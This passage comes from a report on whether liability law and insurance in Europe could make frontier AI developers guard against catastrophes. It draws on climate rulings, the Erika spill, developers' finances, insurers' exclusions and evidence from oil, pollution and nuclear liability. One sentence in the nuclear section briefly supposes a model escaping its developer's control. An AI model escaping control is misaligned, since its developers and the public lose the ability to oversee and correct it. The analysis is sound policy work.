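Climate litigation has tested how far European courts will protect future generations. In *Neubauer*, decided in March 2021, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court found part of the country's climate law unconstitutional because it allowed so much of the remaining emissions budget to be used by 2030 that drastic cuts afterwards would threaten people's freedom. The successful complainants were living people, many of them young enough to experience those later cuts. The court accepted that the state has a duty to protect future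 generations, but held that people not yet born do not yet have enforceable fundamental rights. Parliament tightened the targets within months, and nobody received damages.

The European Court of Human Rights took a similar position in *KlimaSeniorinnen* in April 2024. An association of more than 2,000 older Swiss women had complained that Switzerland was doing too little about climate change, which exposes them to dangerous heat. The court let the association bring the case, partly because future generations cannot take part in today's decisions, and found that Switzerland had violated the right to respect for private and family life. It rejected the complaints of four individual members because they were not affected severely enough. It also explained that the state owes its Convention obligations to people alive now. The association had not asked for damages and received €80,000 for its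 costs.

Both rulings required governments to improve their policies. They suggest that a living person can sometimes base a claim on a danger decades away, and that an association can sue on behalf of a group whose members would fail if they sued individually. A claim for compensation from a company would raise different legal issues.

The closest European example is a claim by Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer who asked the German energy company RWE to pay part of the cost of protecting his house from a glacial lake. In May 2025 the higher regional court in Hamm accepted that a large emitter could in principle owe such a contribution. It dismissed his claim because an expert had put the chance of a flood reaching the house at about 1% over 30 years, which the court considered too low.

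By that measure, catastrophic risk from AI would rarely qualify, because a risk that is large for society can be tiny for each person. In the worked example, a developer without the safeguard has about a 14% chance of causing a disaster within 30 years. If such a disaster would kill 10,000 of the EU's 450 million people, the average resident's chance of being killed by one over those 30 years is about three in a million.

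### Could a public claimant take over?

The *Erika* oil spill is the best evidence that European law can compensate a loss belonging to nobody. The tanker broke up off Brittany in December 1999, and its oil killed tens of thousands of seabirds. Nobody owned the birds, so under the traditional rules there was nobody to compensate for them. French courts nevertheless awarded damages for harm to nature itself, as well as for cleaning beaches and lost tourism, and the Court of Cassation upheld this in September 2012. Roughly €13m of the approximately €200m in damages was for ecological harm.

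France wrote the principle into its Civil Code in 2016. Articles 1246 to 1252 require anyone responsible for ecological damage to repair it, and define the damage as non-negligible harm to ecosystems or to the collective benefits people draw from the environment. The state, the national biodiversity office, local authorities and established environmental associations can all sue. The court orders physical repair first. If that is impossible or insufficient, the defendant pays damages, which the claimant must spend on repairing the environment.

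Under the EU's Environmental Liability Directive of 2004, public authorities can require a company to prevent or repair damage to water, land or protected species and habitats, or do the work themselves and recover the cost. Companies in listed activities, such as handling dangerous chemicals, are liable without fault. Developing AI is not a listed activity, and companies outside the list are liable only for careless damage to protected species and habitats. The directive gives private individuals no right to compensation.

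Some of this would already apply to an AI disaster. If someone used a model to sabotage a chemical plant and poison the Loire, the French state could sue the developer for the ecological damage, but it would have to show that the developer was legally responsible. Extending this approach to other losses would take legislation, and how well it worked would depend on the loss.

Recital 13 of the Environmental Liability Directive gives a useful test: liability works only if there is an identifiable polluter, concrete and quantifiable damage, and a causal link between them. The cost of a public emergency response is easy to quantify, since a government can add up what it spent on vaccines and shelters. A public claimant could also ask for the part of the value of 10,000 lives that relatives cannot claim. That would be harder to defend as compensation, because no fund can repair a death, and the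 defendant would argue that the payment was really a fine. It would still be the largest available addition to expected liability, about €75bn under German awards, as long as the developer could pay it.

Damage to public institutions, such as a loss of trust in courts, fails the test. After the *Erika* sank, scientists could count dead birds and estimate how long a population would need to recover. Surveys can measure trust in courts, but they can't show how much of a decline came from forged videos and how much from a government's own conduct. The claimant would often be that same government, which could use the lawsuit to pressure companies whose products help its critics. The French rule reduces this danger by letting independent associations sue too, but they would face the same measurement problem.

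Human extinction would leave no one to sue, including a public claimant. For that risk, the more relevant part of the French model is Article 1252, which lets a judge order reasonable measures to prevent ecological damage as well as to stop it. A similar power over AI would not depend on anyone surviving to collect damages. But the judge would have to decide which measures were reasonable against a danger that had never materialised, which is closer to a regulator's job than to awarding compensation.

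## Could a frontier developer pay for a catastrophe, and would insurers make it more careful?

Even when a court orders full compensation, victims receive it only if the developer can pay it. As Shavell showed, a judgment-proof company ignores any damages beyond what it could pay.

Whether a company is judgment-proof depends on the size of the disaster as well as the company's assets. A start-up with €100m that could cause €100bn of harm takes account of only a thousandth of it, so in the worked example the €200m safeguard would cut its expected liability by just €300,000 a year. A company with €200bn would take account of all the harm, and would become judgment-proof only for a disaster that caused more than €200bn of harm.

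### What the developers have

Anthropic made its finances public on 26 October 2026, when it filed a prospectus for a stock market listing in New York. Auditors check the annual accounts in such a filing but usually not the half-year ones, so its June 2026 figures are probably unaudited. The cash and revenue in the table come from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026). The prospectus leaves the valuation blank, so the table uses the press figure repeated in Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026).

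OpenAI has not published its accounts, and its own listing should follow next year, according to Parekh (2026) in the newsletter *AI*. Its revenue figure comes from unnamed sources quoted by Axios in September 2026, and its valuation is the one it was seeking from investors that month, according to Bloomberg. Alphabet, Google's parent, is listed and publishes audited annual accounts.

| Company | Cash and short-term investments | Revenue | Valuation |
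|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $131.7bn (June 2026) | $16.3bn (first half of 2026) | $965bn (May 2026 funding round) |
| OpenAI | Not published | Near $70bn a year, based on recent sales | About $1.4tn sought, up from $852bn in March |
| Alphabet | About $127bn (end of 2025) | Just over $400bn (2025) | Trillions of dollars |

Anthropic's first-half net loss of $80.7bn, reported by Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, makes the company look closer to collapse than it is. Of that loss, $72.4bn is an accounting charge, which arose because securities that convert into Anthropic shares had become more valuable. The loss from running the business was $693m, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026).

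Trout asked in December 2025 whether frontier developers could pay about $20bn in damages, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. The largest liability policies, for airlines and nuclear operators, are in the low billions, and a company can combine several. He thought $20bn was extremely unlikely to bankrupt Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon, but could plausibly bankrupt smaller developers, whose main assets were their algorithms and staff. Creditors cannot seize staff, and California's ban on non-compete clauses lets employees leave for a rival. He was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic, which might have been able to raise the money from investors.

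His figures for Anthropic, about $2bn of annualised revenue and a valuation of $60bn, are now far out of date. By June 2026 Anthropic's cash holdings were more than six times the $20bn. OpenAI could probably raise $20bn too, but outsiders cannot check how much it already has.

However, Anthropic has promised much of its money to suppliers of computing power. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts its commitments at $441bn, and The Indian Express cites a New York Times count of up to $807bn over the coming decade, part of it conditional. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026), Anthropic said that many portions of these agreements either cannot be cancelled or require payment whether or not it uses the capacity.

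If a disaster bankrupted the company, its suppliers would claim alongside the victims. Suppose it had $130bn left and owed $200bn to each group. Without special priority, the victims would split the money equally with the suppliers and recover $65bn, about a third of what they were owed. Giving victims priority would affect compensation more than deterrence, because the shareholders would lose everything with or without it.

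### Why a valuation cannot pay victims but can still deter

A company's valuation is what investors would pay for all its shares, which depends mostly on the profits they expect. The company cannot spend it. To pay victims more than the cash it holds, it would have to borrow or sell new shares after the disaster.

Suppose a developer valued at €1tn owes €200bn in damages. If investors think the business is still worth €600bn before it pays the damages, it can raise the money by selling new shares equal to a third of the company. But if customers have left and governments have suspended its models, the business might be worth only €100bn. Nobody would put €200bn into it, so it would go bankrupt. The disasters with the most victims are also the most likely to reduce the developer's value so much that it can't raise enough to compensate them.

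If a catastrophe would wipe out the shareholders' whole €1tn, a safeguard that cuts its annual probability by 0.3 percentage points is still worth €3bn a year to them, 15 times what it costs. Trout criticises the standard judgment-proof model for counting a company's current financial assets but ignoring the future profits that bankruptcy would take away.

Liability provides only part of this incentive. In the example where the business falls to €100bn, shareholders lose €900bn before any court awards damages, and liability can take only the remaining €100bn. The amount the developer can pay, t, is whatever value survives the disaster's other effects. Liability therefore adds little to a developer's incentives when a disaster would destroy its business anyway, and adds most when the business would survive, for example because the harm fell on strangers and customers kept paying.

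A high valuation also deters a developer only while it lasts. If the AI boom ended, a developer with large computing bills and a low share price would have little left to lose and might release a risky model as its best chance of survival.

Shareholders may not make the decisions, either. After Anthropic's listing, a single share controlled by its seven co-founders will carry 50.1% of the votes on key matters. The co-founders presumably hold much of their own wealth in the company, so a collapse would hurt them too, but outside investors who wanted more caution could not outvote them.

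Trout doubts that money drives these decisions. He guesses that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI would not behave much differently if their companies had to hold $20bn, or even $80bn, in cash in case of a major accident. He thinks the race for market share and the founders' optimism matter more. This is only an intuition, but if he is right, it undermines liability as well as insurance, because a founder who ignores an $80bn reserve would probably also ignore a small chance of losing $80bn in court.

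### Collecting a European judgment

Victims also have to reach the developer's property. Inside the EU this is fairly easy, because a judgment from one member state is enforceable in all the others. Victims could seize an American developer's European bank accounts, the fees that European customers owe it, and its shares in its subsidiaries.

Victims would find it harder to seize the subsidiaries' own property, because each subsidiary is a separate company. If they win only against the American parent, they normally cannot seize its Irish subsidiary's offices. If they sue the subsidiary as an importer or authorised representative under the new Product Liability Directive, they can collect from it but not from the parent. Google has large data centres in several EU countries, but the European subsidiaries of Anthropic and OpenAI probably own little compared with their parents. A developer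 could also appoint a representative with almost no assets, from which victims could collect very little.

For the rest, victims would have to go to an American court. No treaty in force requires American courts to recognise European judgments. The United States signed the 2019 Hague Judgments Convention, which the EU applies, but has not ratified it. State law, however, is quite favourable to foreign claimants. California's statute generally requires its courts to recognise final foreign money judgments. Its exception for fines and penalties should not matter, because European awards are compensatory.

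The developer's main defence would be that the European court lacked proper jurisdiction over it. California courts would probably refuse to enforce a French judgment that relied only on the victim's French nationality. A judgment from the place where the harm occurred, against a company that sold its model there, would have a much better chance. The developer also largely gives up this defence if it appears in the European court and argues the merits.

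A developer might argue instead that a model's answers are protected speech and that the judgment offends American public policy. In 2010 Congress barred American courts from recognising foreign defamation judgments that fall short of American free speech protections. That law does not cover injuries from a cyberattack or a weapon, but Congress could pass a similar one to protect AI companies from foreign claims, especially if it considered the companies vital to national security.

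These obstacles matter most for medium-sized claims. A developer that wants to stay in the European market has a strong reason to pay a €1bn judgment, since victims could otherwise keep seizing its European income. A claim larger than its expected European profits might lead it to leave and fight the claim in American courts. If the claims bankrupted it, European victims would normally have to file them in an American bankruptcy court.

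### What insurers cover

Frontier developers typically buy general liability insurance, which covers injuries and damaged property; technology insurance, which covers losses caused by faulty products or services; and cyber insurance, which covers data breaches and similar incidents. When Trout wrote, few of these policies mentioned AI, but insurance brokers expected them to cover most AI losses seen by then, such as those from invented answers or copyright violations. Courts tend to interpret unclear policies in the customer's favour.

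Insurers can now avoid these losses more easily. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. An insurer that adopts them no longer has to argue about whether an old policy covers a chatbot.

Exclusions for catastrophes are older. According to Trout, existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. If a hostile state used an AI model to attack a power grid, both the war and infrastructure exclusions could apply. Each policy also limits what the insurer pays for a single error, however many people sue. If the limit is $5m and a flaw in a model leads to 50 lawsuits, the insurer pays at most $5m in total.

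Some insurers sell cover designed for AI. In 2025, for example, underwriters at Lloyd's of London began offering a policy that pays out when an AI tool performs worse than it did when the insurer's partner tested it. The partner does inspect the tool, but only to see whether a company's chatbot gives accurate answers, not whether the underlying model could help someone build a weapon. Limits on AI cover are usually in the millions or tens of millions.

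The Financial Times reported in October 2025, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had secured up to $300m of cover for AI risks, though another source said the amount was much lower. It also reported that OpenAI had considered setting aside investors' money to cover claims. Even $300m would be a small part of the €4.6bn that relatives could claim for 10,000 deaths under German awards. Many large companies, including Alphabet, own a captive, a subsidiary that insures its parent. A captive doesn't bring in outside money for victims unless it buys insurance itself, and it can insure its parent without any outsider approving the parent's safety measures.

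Trout asked people in the industry what it would cost to insure a frontier developer specifically against catastrophes. They expected a handful of insurers to offer a few hundred million dollars of cover for about 6% to 10% of the limit each year, and hardly any to offer much more than $500m. Typical cyber insurance costs between 0.05% and 0.5% of the limit.

At 6% to 10% a year, $500m of cover would cost $30m to $50m annually. In the worked example, the chance of a disaster without the safeguard is 0.5% a year, so the insurer's average payout would be only $2.5m a year. Insurers are probably charging extra because they don't know how large the risk is, though they may instead believe it is far higher than 0.5%.

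No insurer has publicly described basing a frontier developer's premium on a check of its defences against catastrophic misuse. Some may do so privately, but with coverage limits this low they would have little reason to spend much on these checks.

### When insurance makes a company more careful

Insurance can make a company more careless, because someone else pays for its accidents. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurance can also make a company more careful if the insurer inspects it, charges less when the company is safer, or refuses to cover it until it improves. Some legal scholars call this "regulation by insurance".

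Shavell's model shows that a judgment-proof company has little reason to buy full cover. If a developer with €50bn insured against a €100bn disaster, half of its premium would pay for damages it could never have paid itself. In his model, such a company would buy no insurance if it cared only about its average profit.

Shavell found that if the law required full cover, companies would take the right amount of care if insurers could observe it and adjust the premium. Otherwise, companies would take no care at all, since the premium would be the same either way. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, adds that such requirements can undesirably keep companies with few assets out of an activity.

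Trout puts the limit on commercial cover at $20bn. The developer with €50bn refused the €200m safeguard because it would cut expected liability by only €150m a year. Suppose that developer had to buy about as much insurance as Trout's limit, €20bn, which paid out only after its own money ran out. The insurer would expect to pay €100m a year (0.5% of €20bn) without the safeguard and €40m with it. If the premium matched these expected payouts, the safeguard would also save the developer €60m in premiums, bringing the total saving to €210m, and the developer would buy it. If the premium were the same with or without the safeguard, the saving would stay at €150m and the developer would still refuse the safeguard.

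The effect of insurance on safety also depends on which part of the loss it covers. If the insurer paid the first €20bn of damages and ignored the developer's safety measures, a disaster costing €20bn or less would cost the developer nothing, and liability would give it no reason to prevent one. Insurance that covers only the damages the developer couldn't pay itself would leave its existing incentive unchanged.

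Trout expects insurers to improve frontier safety under certain conditions. They should cover a few large developers for specific catastrophes, with limits of about $2bn or more, because insurers give far more attention to policies above roughly $100m than to small ones. The law should stop insurers from excluding those catastrophes and stop developers from using captives, which are insurers they own themselves. The best insurer would be a specialist with no competitors, ideally a mutual, which its customers own. A mutual's customers share the benefit of any accident it prevents, and an insurer without competitors has no rivals to copy its safety research.

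The insurance market in 2026 meets none of these conditions, and Trout doesn't expect it to without a legal requirement.

Insurers can also protect a customer from lawsuits without making it safer. Trout cites research finding that cyber insurers hired lawyers who helped keep damaging information hidden. In Europe, a frontier developer's insurer might advise it not to put safety concerns in writing. Trout thinks strict liability reduces this problem, since it leaves lawyers less to argue about. Under a fault rule, an insurer that covered every developer might prefer to keep industry standards low, because higher ones would make more of its customers liable. The insurer would help the worst developers catch up but have less reason to pay for research that raised the standard for everyone.

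The strongest evidence that monitoring works comes from an American study of motorists who let their insurer track their driving. They were already safer than average, and became about 30% safer while they were being tracked. But car insurers can observe hard braking thousands of times and compare it with millions of accidents, and nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes.

The critics Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff therefore argue that insurers would struggle to tell a safe frontier developer from a dangerous one. Trout concedes this, but replies that insurers could still insist on specific precautions, as cyber insurers do when they require customers to protect accounts with more than a password. They could also base premiums on rough measures such as company size. That might discourage developers from growing too fast, but it would not reward the safeguard, because a careful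 company would pay as much as a careless one of the same size.

Insurers have also missed whole categories of disaster. Few had priced in terrorism on the scale of September 2001 or the business closures of the COVID-19 pandemic. Trout points out that governments did not foresee these either, and that insurers improved once they knew what to look for. After an AI catastrophe, insurers might not get the chance to improve.

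### How large a disaster could they pay for?

The wrongful-death awards calculated earlier, from €0.46m per death in Germany to €2.36m at the top of the Italian range, give a rough answer. The table assumes that the developer is always liable and faces only relatives' claims.

| Deaths | Total damages | Who could pay |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | €4.6bn to €24bn | Anthropic and Alphabet from cash, OpenAI probably |
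| 100,000 | €46bn to €236bn | Alphabet, with borrowing at the upper end; Anthropic from cash only at the lower end |
| 1 million | €460bn to €2.4tn | Nobody from cash; the largest companies might raise the lowest amount if their business survived |

At $1.20 to the euro, Anthropic held about €110bn in cash in June 2026. That would cover compensation for around 240,000 deaths under German awards or 47,000 under the highest Italian ones. A start-up with €1bn would run out of money after about 2,200 deaths under German awards or 420 under the highest Italian ones.

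Below those thresholds, a developer's limited means do not weaken its incentive to take care. But those thresholds are high partly because damages for a death are low under European law. At the OECD's figure of about €8m per death, Anthropic's cash would cover fewer than 14,000 deaths. Liability also gives a developer no reason to account for losses that the law does not recognise, such as most of the cost of a blackout, however much money it has.

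Beyond those points, a larger disaster does not increase the amount a developer can expect to pay. If liability for 300,000 deaths would bankrupt a company, it would pay no more for 3 million.

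## How have firms in other industries responded to liability for rare disasters?

Companies that handle toxic waste, oil or nuclear fuel have faced large liabilities for decades. When the law changes for some of them and not others, economists can compare the two groups to see whether liability makes companies safer. Disasters are too rare for this comparison, so researchers usually measure leaks, spills and emissions instead. Many companies did become more careful, but others moved their hazardous work into companies that didn't have the money to pay for the damage.

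### Giving the dangerous work to a smaller company

In 1973 Allied Chemical, a large American manufacturer, contracted out its production of a pesticide called Kepone to Life Sciences Products, a small firm that two former Allied employees owned and ran. According to *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 1999), Kepone dust covered the floor of the new plant, and both companies illegally discharged the pesticide into the James River in Virginia. Life Sciences never paid its $3.8m fine, because by then it was worth only $32. However, a federal judge fined Allied about $13m in 1976 for polluting the river.

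Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, looked for evidence that large companies across the American economy shifted dangerous work to small ones between 1967 and 1980. They studied hazards such as workplace carcinogens, which make people ill many years after exposure. A small company may have closed by the time the claims arrive, which gives large companies a reason to shift the work. Ringleb and Wiggins link changes in liability rules in the early 1970s to substantial changes in the rate at which small corporations entered risky industries.

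Tougher liability can also increase the number of small firms without any evasion. Hamilton (1998), in *Taxation, Fines, and Producer Liability Rules*, shows mathematically that it can attract new firms even if every firm can pay in full. This happens when liability adds more to the cost of expanding a plant than to its average cost. Existing firms then maximize profit by producing less, which can leave room for others. In this model the new firms take the right amount of care, whereas firms set up to avoid claims would not, so the number of small firms alone is not a reliable measure of evasion.

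Alberini and Austin therefore looked at spills. Most American states have their own version of Superfund, the 1980 federal law that makes polluters pay for cleaning up contaminated sites. In 1987, 27 states imposed strict liability under these laws, and by 1995, 40 did. The others required proof of negligence. The two economists had earlier found more spills in the strict liability states, but states with serious spills were also more likely to adopt strict liability. Once they modelled the states' choice of law, strict liability appeared to make spills less serious.

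This result is somewhat fragile because it appears only after the statistical correction, though there is good reason for the correction. Alberini and Austin also found signs that companies under strict liability passed risky processes to smaller firms. Another version of *Accidents Waiting to Happen* is more cautious and says that small firms may have specialised in riskier work without becoming more numerous.

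The US Supreme Court's 1998 decision in *United States v. Bestfoods* provides cleaner evidence. The court held that a parent company is liable as the operator of a subsidiary's polluted site only if the parent ran the site itself. Courts in some parts of the country had previously held parents liable if they controlled the subsidiary, or merely could have. Courts elsewhere already applied a narrower standard, so the decision changed little there.

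Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared plants in the two areas, using a sample of 6,953 parent companies. In the five years after the decision, plants whose parents had gained protection released 5% to 9% more toxic waste into the ground. They made 15% to 17% fewer of the changes to equipment and processes that reduce pollution, while their production and employment did not rise. The increase in releases came mainly from subsidiaries less able to pay their debts, and from parents that were close to financial distress or already had environmental liabilities.

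The study shows that large companies respond to a change in who pays, even when the sums are uncertain and years away. But it covers routine emissions rather than disasters, so it does not show how the decision affected the risk of a catastrophe. The Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries* reports a much larger figure, with an extra layer of corporate hierarchy associated with 39% more toxic emissions. This is a correlation, though, and companies with dirtier businesses may have more layers for other reasons.

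A frontier developer would find it hard to copy Allied by outsourcing training, because training a model costs far more than a small firm can afford. It could more easily hand over deployment by licensing its model to small companies that run it in hospitals or chemical plants, and leaving them to face the claims. The new Product Liability Directive partly prevents this because it also makes the maker of a defective component liable for the full damage. The developer's liability is less clear if the small company retrains the model, since the developer could argue that the defect arose afterwards.

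A large company could also put its AI business in a subsidiary. If the subsidiary had €5bn, the €200m safeguard in the worked example would cut its expected liability by only €15m a year, however rich the parent was. European courts generally treat a parent and its subsidiary as separate. In competition law, however, the CJEU presumes that a parent controls a wholly owned subsidiary and allows regulators to fine the parent for the subsidiary's cartel. No general rule like this covers harm caused by products.

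### Making companies prove that they can pay

Oil and gas companies are supposed to plug their wells when they finish with them, because an open well can pollute groundwater. Many small Texas drillers went out of business and left their wells open. In 2001 Texas passed a law that made every driller post a bond, a guarantee that pays the state if the driller does not. The requirement took effect between March 2002 and February 2003, as each company renewed its annual licence. For most companies the amount ranged from $25,000 to $250,000, depending on how many wells they had.

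*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) found that the requirement greatly improved small firms' environmental record. Most of the production that small firms gave up moved to larger firms with better records. The online appendix reports that 28% of the smallest fifth of drillers left the industry in the year the rule took effect, up from about 17% the year before, while the rate for the largest fifth stayed at about 7%. The number of unplugged wells abandoned by departing companies fell from about 16 a month to about 3. Violations of water protection rules fell by almost a quarter.

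Blowouts, or uncontrolled releases of oil or gas from a well, are the closest thing to a disaster in this study. Blowouts per active drilling rig fell by 69%, or by 51% when Boomhower used neighbouring Louisiana as a comparison. He could not reliably match blowouts to companies, so he could not establish that small drillers were responsible for the fall.

According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), the large drillers' violations hardly changed after the bond requirement took effect, presumably because they could already pay for the damage they caused. Most of the others were tiny, and those in the smallest fifth earned at most about $27,000 a year in revenue. Anthropic has far more money, but it could not pay for an accident that killed a million people, just as a small driller could not pay for a leaking well, and no insurer sells a bond large enough to cover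 such an accident.

Bonds also don't stop companies from passing risks on. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026), in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, tracked hundreds of thousands of well transfers between 1992 and 2023. Low-value wells were especially likely to go to low-value companies, and transferred wells were less likely to be plugged. An AI developer could similarly sell an outdated but still dangerous model to a company with few assets.

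The case of underground fuel tanks shows that the price of insurance matters, as well as whether firms have it. In the late 1980s, new federal rules required US petrol stations to show that they could pay for leaks from their tanks, and many states responded by setting up public funds to cover the cost. A station typically paid about $100 a year per tank, whether the tank was new or rusting. Michigan's fund ran out of money, and from July 1995 tank owners there had to buy private insurance. Illinois and Indiana kept their funds.

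Private insurers charged more for risky tanks. In 2004, one insurer charged $185 a year for a new double-walled tank and $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. In *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011) calculated that a double-walled tank cost at most about $3,000 more to buy and saved its owner more than $5,300 in premiums over 30 years, in present value. They then compared leaks in the three states.

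| State | Cover after mid-1995 | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1990–94 | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Private insurance | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois | State fund | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana | State fund | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Yin and colleagues estimate that private insurance prevented more than 3,000 leaks in Michigan over eight years, saving about $400m in cleanup costs. They assume that without it, Michigan's leak rate would have fallen by as many leaks per 100 sites as its neighbours' rates did. Michigan started with more leaks, so it may be fairer to assume the same percentage fall as in Illinois. Private insurance would then have prevented about 2,000 leaks, which is still a large effect. Stations closed at about the same rate in all three states, so closures do not explain the difference.

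Every station in the comparison had some kind of cover, so the evidence supports insurance that costs less for safer companies, not insurance in general. *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011) adds that a regulator only needs to check that a company has insurance, which is easier than checking whether it manages its risks well.

Firms can insure against liability for rare disasters only if insurers are willing to sell the cover, and they may not be. According to *Environmental Risk Management Through Insurance*, at least a dozen American insurers offered pollution cover by 1983, and more than 40 had formed a pool to share the risk. By the end of 1984, the London companies that insured the insurers had withdrawn. Only about eight insurers worldwide still offered pollution cover, and only two of them covered plants such as chemical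 works, where a catastrophe was most likely.

Many petrol stations could not get insurance in the 1980s either, which is one reason the states created their funds. If the EU required frontier developers to buy insurance that nobody would sell, governments might feel obliged to provide it. The experience of Illinois and Indiana suggests that a public scheme with a flat price would give developers little reason to be careful.

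### Tankers after the *Exxon Valdez*

The US Oil Pollution Act of 1990, passed after the *Exxon Valdez* spill in Alaska, made tanker owners and operators strictly liable for cleanup costs and damage. It raised the basic limit on their liability from $150 to $1,200 per gross ton and allowed states to impose unlimited liability. It also required owners to prove they could pay and phased out single-hull tankers.

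Tankers spilled much less oil in American waters in the years after the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. In 1998, a National Research Council committee partly credited shipowners' greater awareness of what a spill could cost them. Single-hull ships still carried much of the oil then, so the Act's double-hull requirement cannot explain most of the early improvement. But the Act changed many things at once, and inspections became stricter. Large spills were also declining worldwide before 1990, from about 25 a year in the 1970s to about 9 a year in the 1980s. Liability probably helped, but it is hard to say how much.

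Some companies tried to avoid the new liability. In June 1990, while Congress was still finishing the Act, Shell announced that it would stop sending its own tankers to most American ports and rely on other owners' ships. The established shipping insurers refused to provide the guarantees that the Act required, and the industry warned that oil imports might stop. Specialist insurers began providing the guarantees at the end of 1994, just as the requirement took effect. A legal requirement can therefore create an insurance market, at least for a risk with a long history of claims.

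European countries rely on international conventions instead. The shipowner is strictly liable and must have insurance, but only up to a cap. A fund financed by oil importers covers damage above the cap, up to a further limit. Importers contribute according to how much oil they receive, so those that hire safer ships pay no less, as under the flat pricing that Michigan gave up.

After the *Erika* oil spill, the liability of the ship's owner, a small Maltese company, was capped at about €13m, a small fraction of the damages that French courts later awarded. The courts also held the oil company Total liable because it had been reckless in approving the ship, which it had chartered but did not own. A similar rule for AI would let victims claim from a developer that recklessly supplied a dangerous model to a company that could not pay.

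### Nuclear power's capped liability

Most of the countries in western Europe that have had nuclear power plants follow the Paris Convention of 1960. It makes a plant's operator strictly and exclusively liable for an accident, so victims cannot sue, for example, the company that supplied a faulty valve. In return, countries may cap the operator's liability, though the cap must now be at least €700m, and the operator must have insurance or other funds to cover it. A companion treaty adds public money to bring total compensation up to €1.5bn. Germany set no cap and required operators to have €2.5bn available.

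The US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 has a similar effect. Victims can still sue a supplier, but the operator's insurance pays. Each plant site has $500m of insurance. If damage exceeds that, the owners of all the country's reactors contribute up to about $166m per reactor, bringing the total to around $16bn.

Trout (2024) argues in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* that AI law should copy this model. Frontier developers would have strict, exclusive and capped liability for "Critical AI Occurrences", meaning events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have, and would have to insure against it. A company's assets already limit what it can pay, so if the law set the cap well above those assets and required insurance up to it, victims could recover more than they can now. Trout suggests that raising the cap far above about $200bn would only make developers do less, without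 making them more careful.

In the worked example, a cap of €700m would reduce the safeguard's benefit to a strictly liable developer from €300m a year to €2.1m. A cap of $200bn (about €167bn) would leave the full €300m because it is higher than the €100bn of harm. But Trout himself later estimated that commercial insurers could cover only about $20bn. He expects governments to deal with the part that nobody can insure.

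Exclusive liability keeps premiums down, because insurers don't have to cover several companies for the same accident. But it gives nobody else a financial reason to take care, including DNA makers that could screen their customers and hospitals that could refuse to connect an AI agent to their ventilators. Trout replies that developers are usually best placed to prevent the largest accidents, and that others can do less as models become more autonomous. This argument is strong when a model escapes its developer's control, but weaker for misuse, where other companies can often stop the criminal.

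Trout's strongest evidence is what the insurers did. American Nuclear Insurers, the only US provider of this liability cover, sends specialist engineers to inspect plants and shares their recommendations with the operators. The power companies' mutual insurer, which covers other losses, requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's own body for inspecting plants and spreading good practice.

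INPO did influence nuclear companies. In 1988 it told the board of the Philadelphia Electric Company that managers had ignored its warnings about the Peach Bottom plant, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. But the federal regulator had already closed the plant in 1987 because operators had been sleeping in the control room. Trout himself lists the constant threat of regulation as one of the reasons INPO worked.

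The timing also makes it hard to credit liability for the industry's safety record. Price-Anderson and its insurers had been in place for 22 years when the Three Mile Island plant partly melted down in 1979, and the industry created INPO only after that accident. The accident led to about $71m in payments to the public and their lawyers, while cleaning up the reactor cost nearly $1bn. The owner's largest losses were therefore to its own business, which it would have wanted to avoid even without liability.

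The industries also differ in how much their firms compete. In the 1980s, most American power companies were regional monopolies whose regulators let them add safety costs to customers' bills. They could share information about their mistakes without helping a rival. Frontier developers compete for the same customers and staff, and details about a model's weaknesses can reveal how it was built. They might still share incident reports, as airlines do, but they have much more to lose from opening their laboratories to one another.

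Insurers covered nuclear plants without a long record of accidents by using engineers' models of how a reactor could fail, and Trout expects AI insurers to do something similar. However, even good engineering models can be badly wrong about rare events. In 1975 an American government study put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. Since then, at least five power reactors worldwide have suffered major core melts in roughly 20,000 years of combined operation, or about one in 4,000 per reactor per year. The study covered only two American designs, so the comparison is rough. But engineers understood those reactors much better than anyone understands a frontier AI model.

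### Is there comparable European evidence?

All the statistical studies described so far are American, and European records make similar studies difficult. When the European Commission reviewed the Environmental Liability Directive in 2016, it counted about 1,245 cases between 2007 and 2013. Hungary and Poland accounted for 86% of them, and 11 member states reported none. Those 11 surely had environmental damage but handled it under other national laws, so comparing countries' figures would mostly measure how governments classify cases.

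Germany imposed unlimited liability for nuclear accidents, while neighbouring France capped it. Neither country has had an accident serious enough to test its rules, so the comparison does not provide a natural experiment.

American results may overstate the effect of liability in Europe, because American claimants can demand large numbers of internal documents, juries can award punitive damages, and lawyers often work for a share of the winnings. But the Texas and Michigan results came from rules requiring companies to show that money was available, and did not depend on punitive damages or juries. The EU could adopt such rules without changing how its courts award damages.

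### How managers treat remote losses

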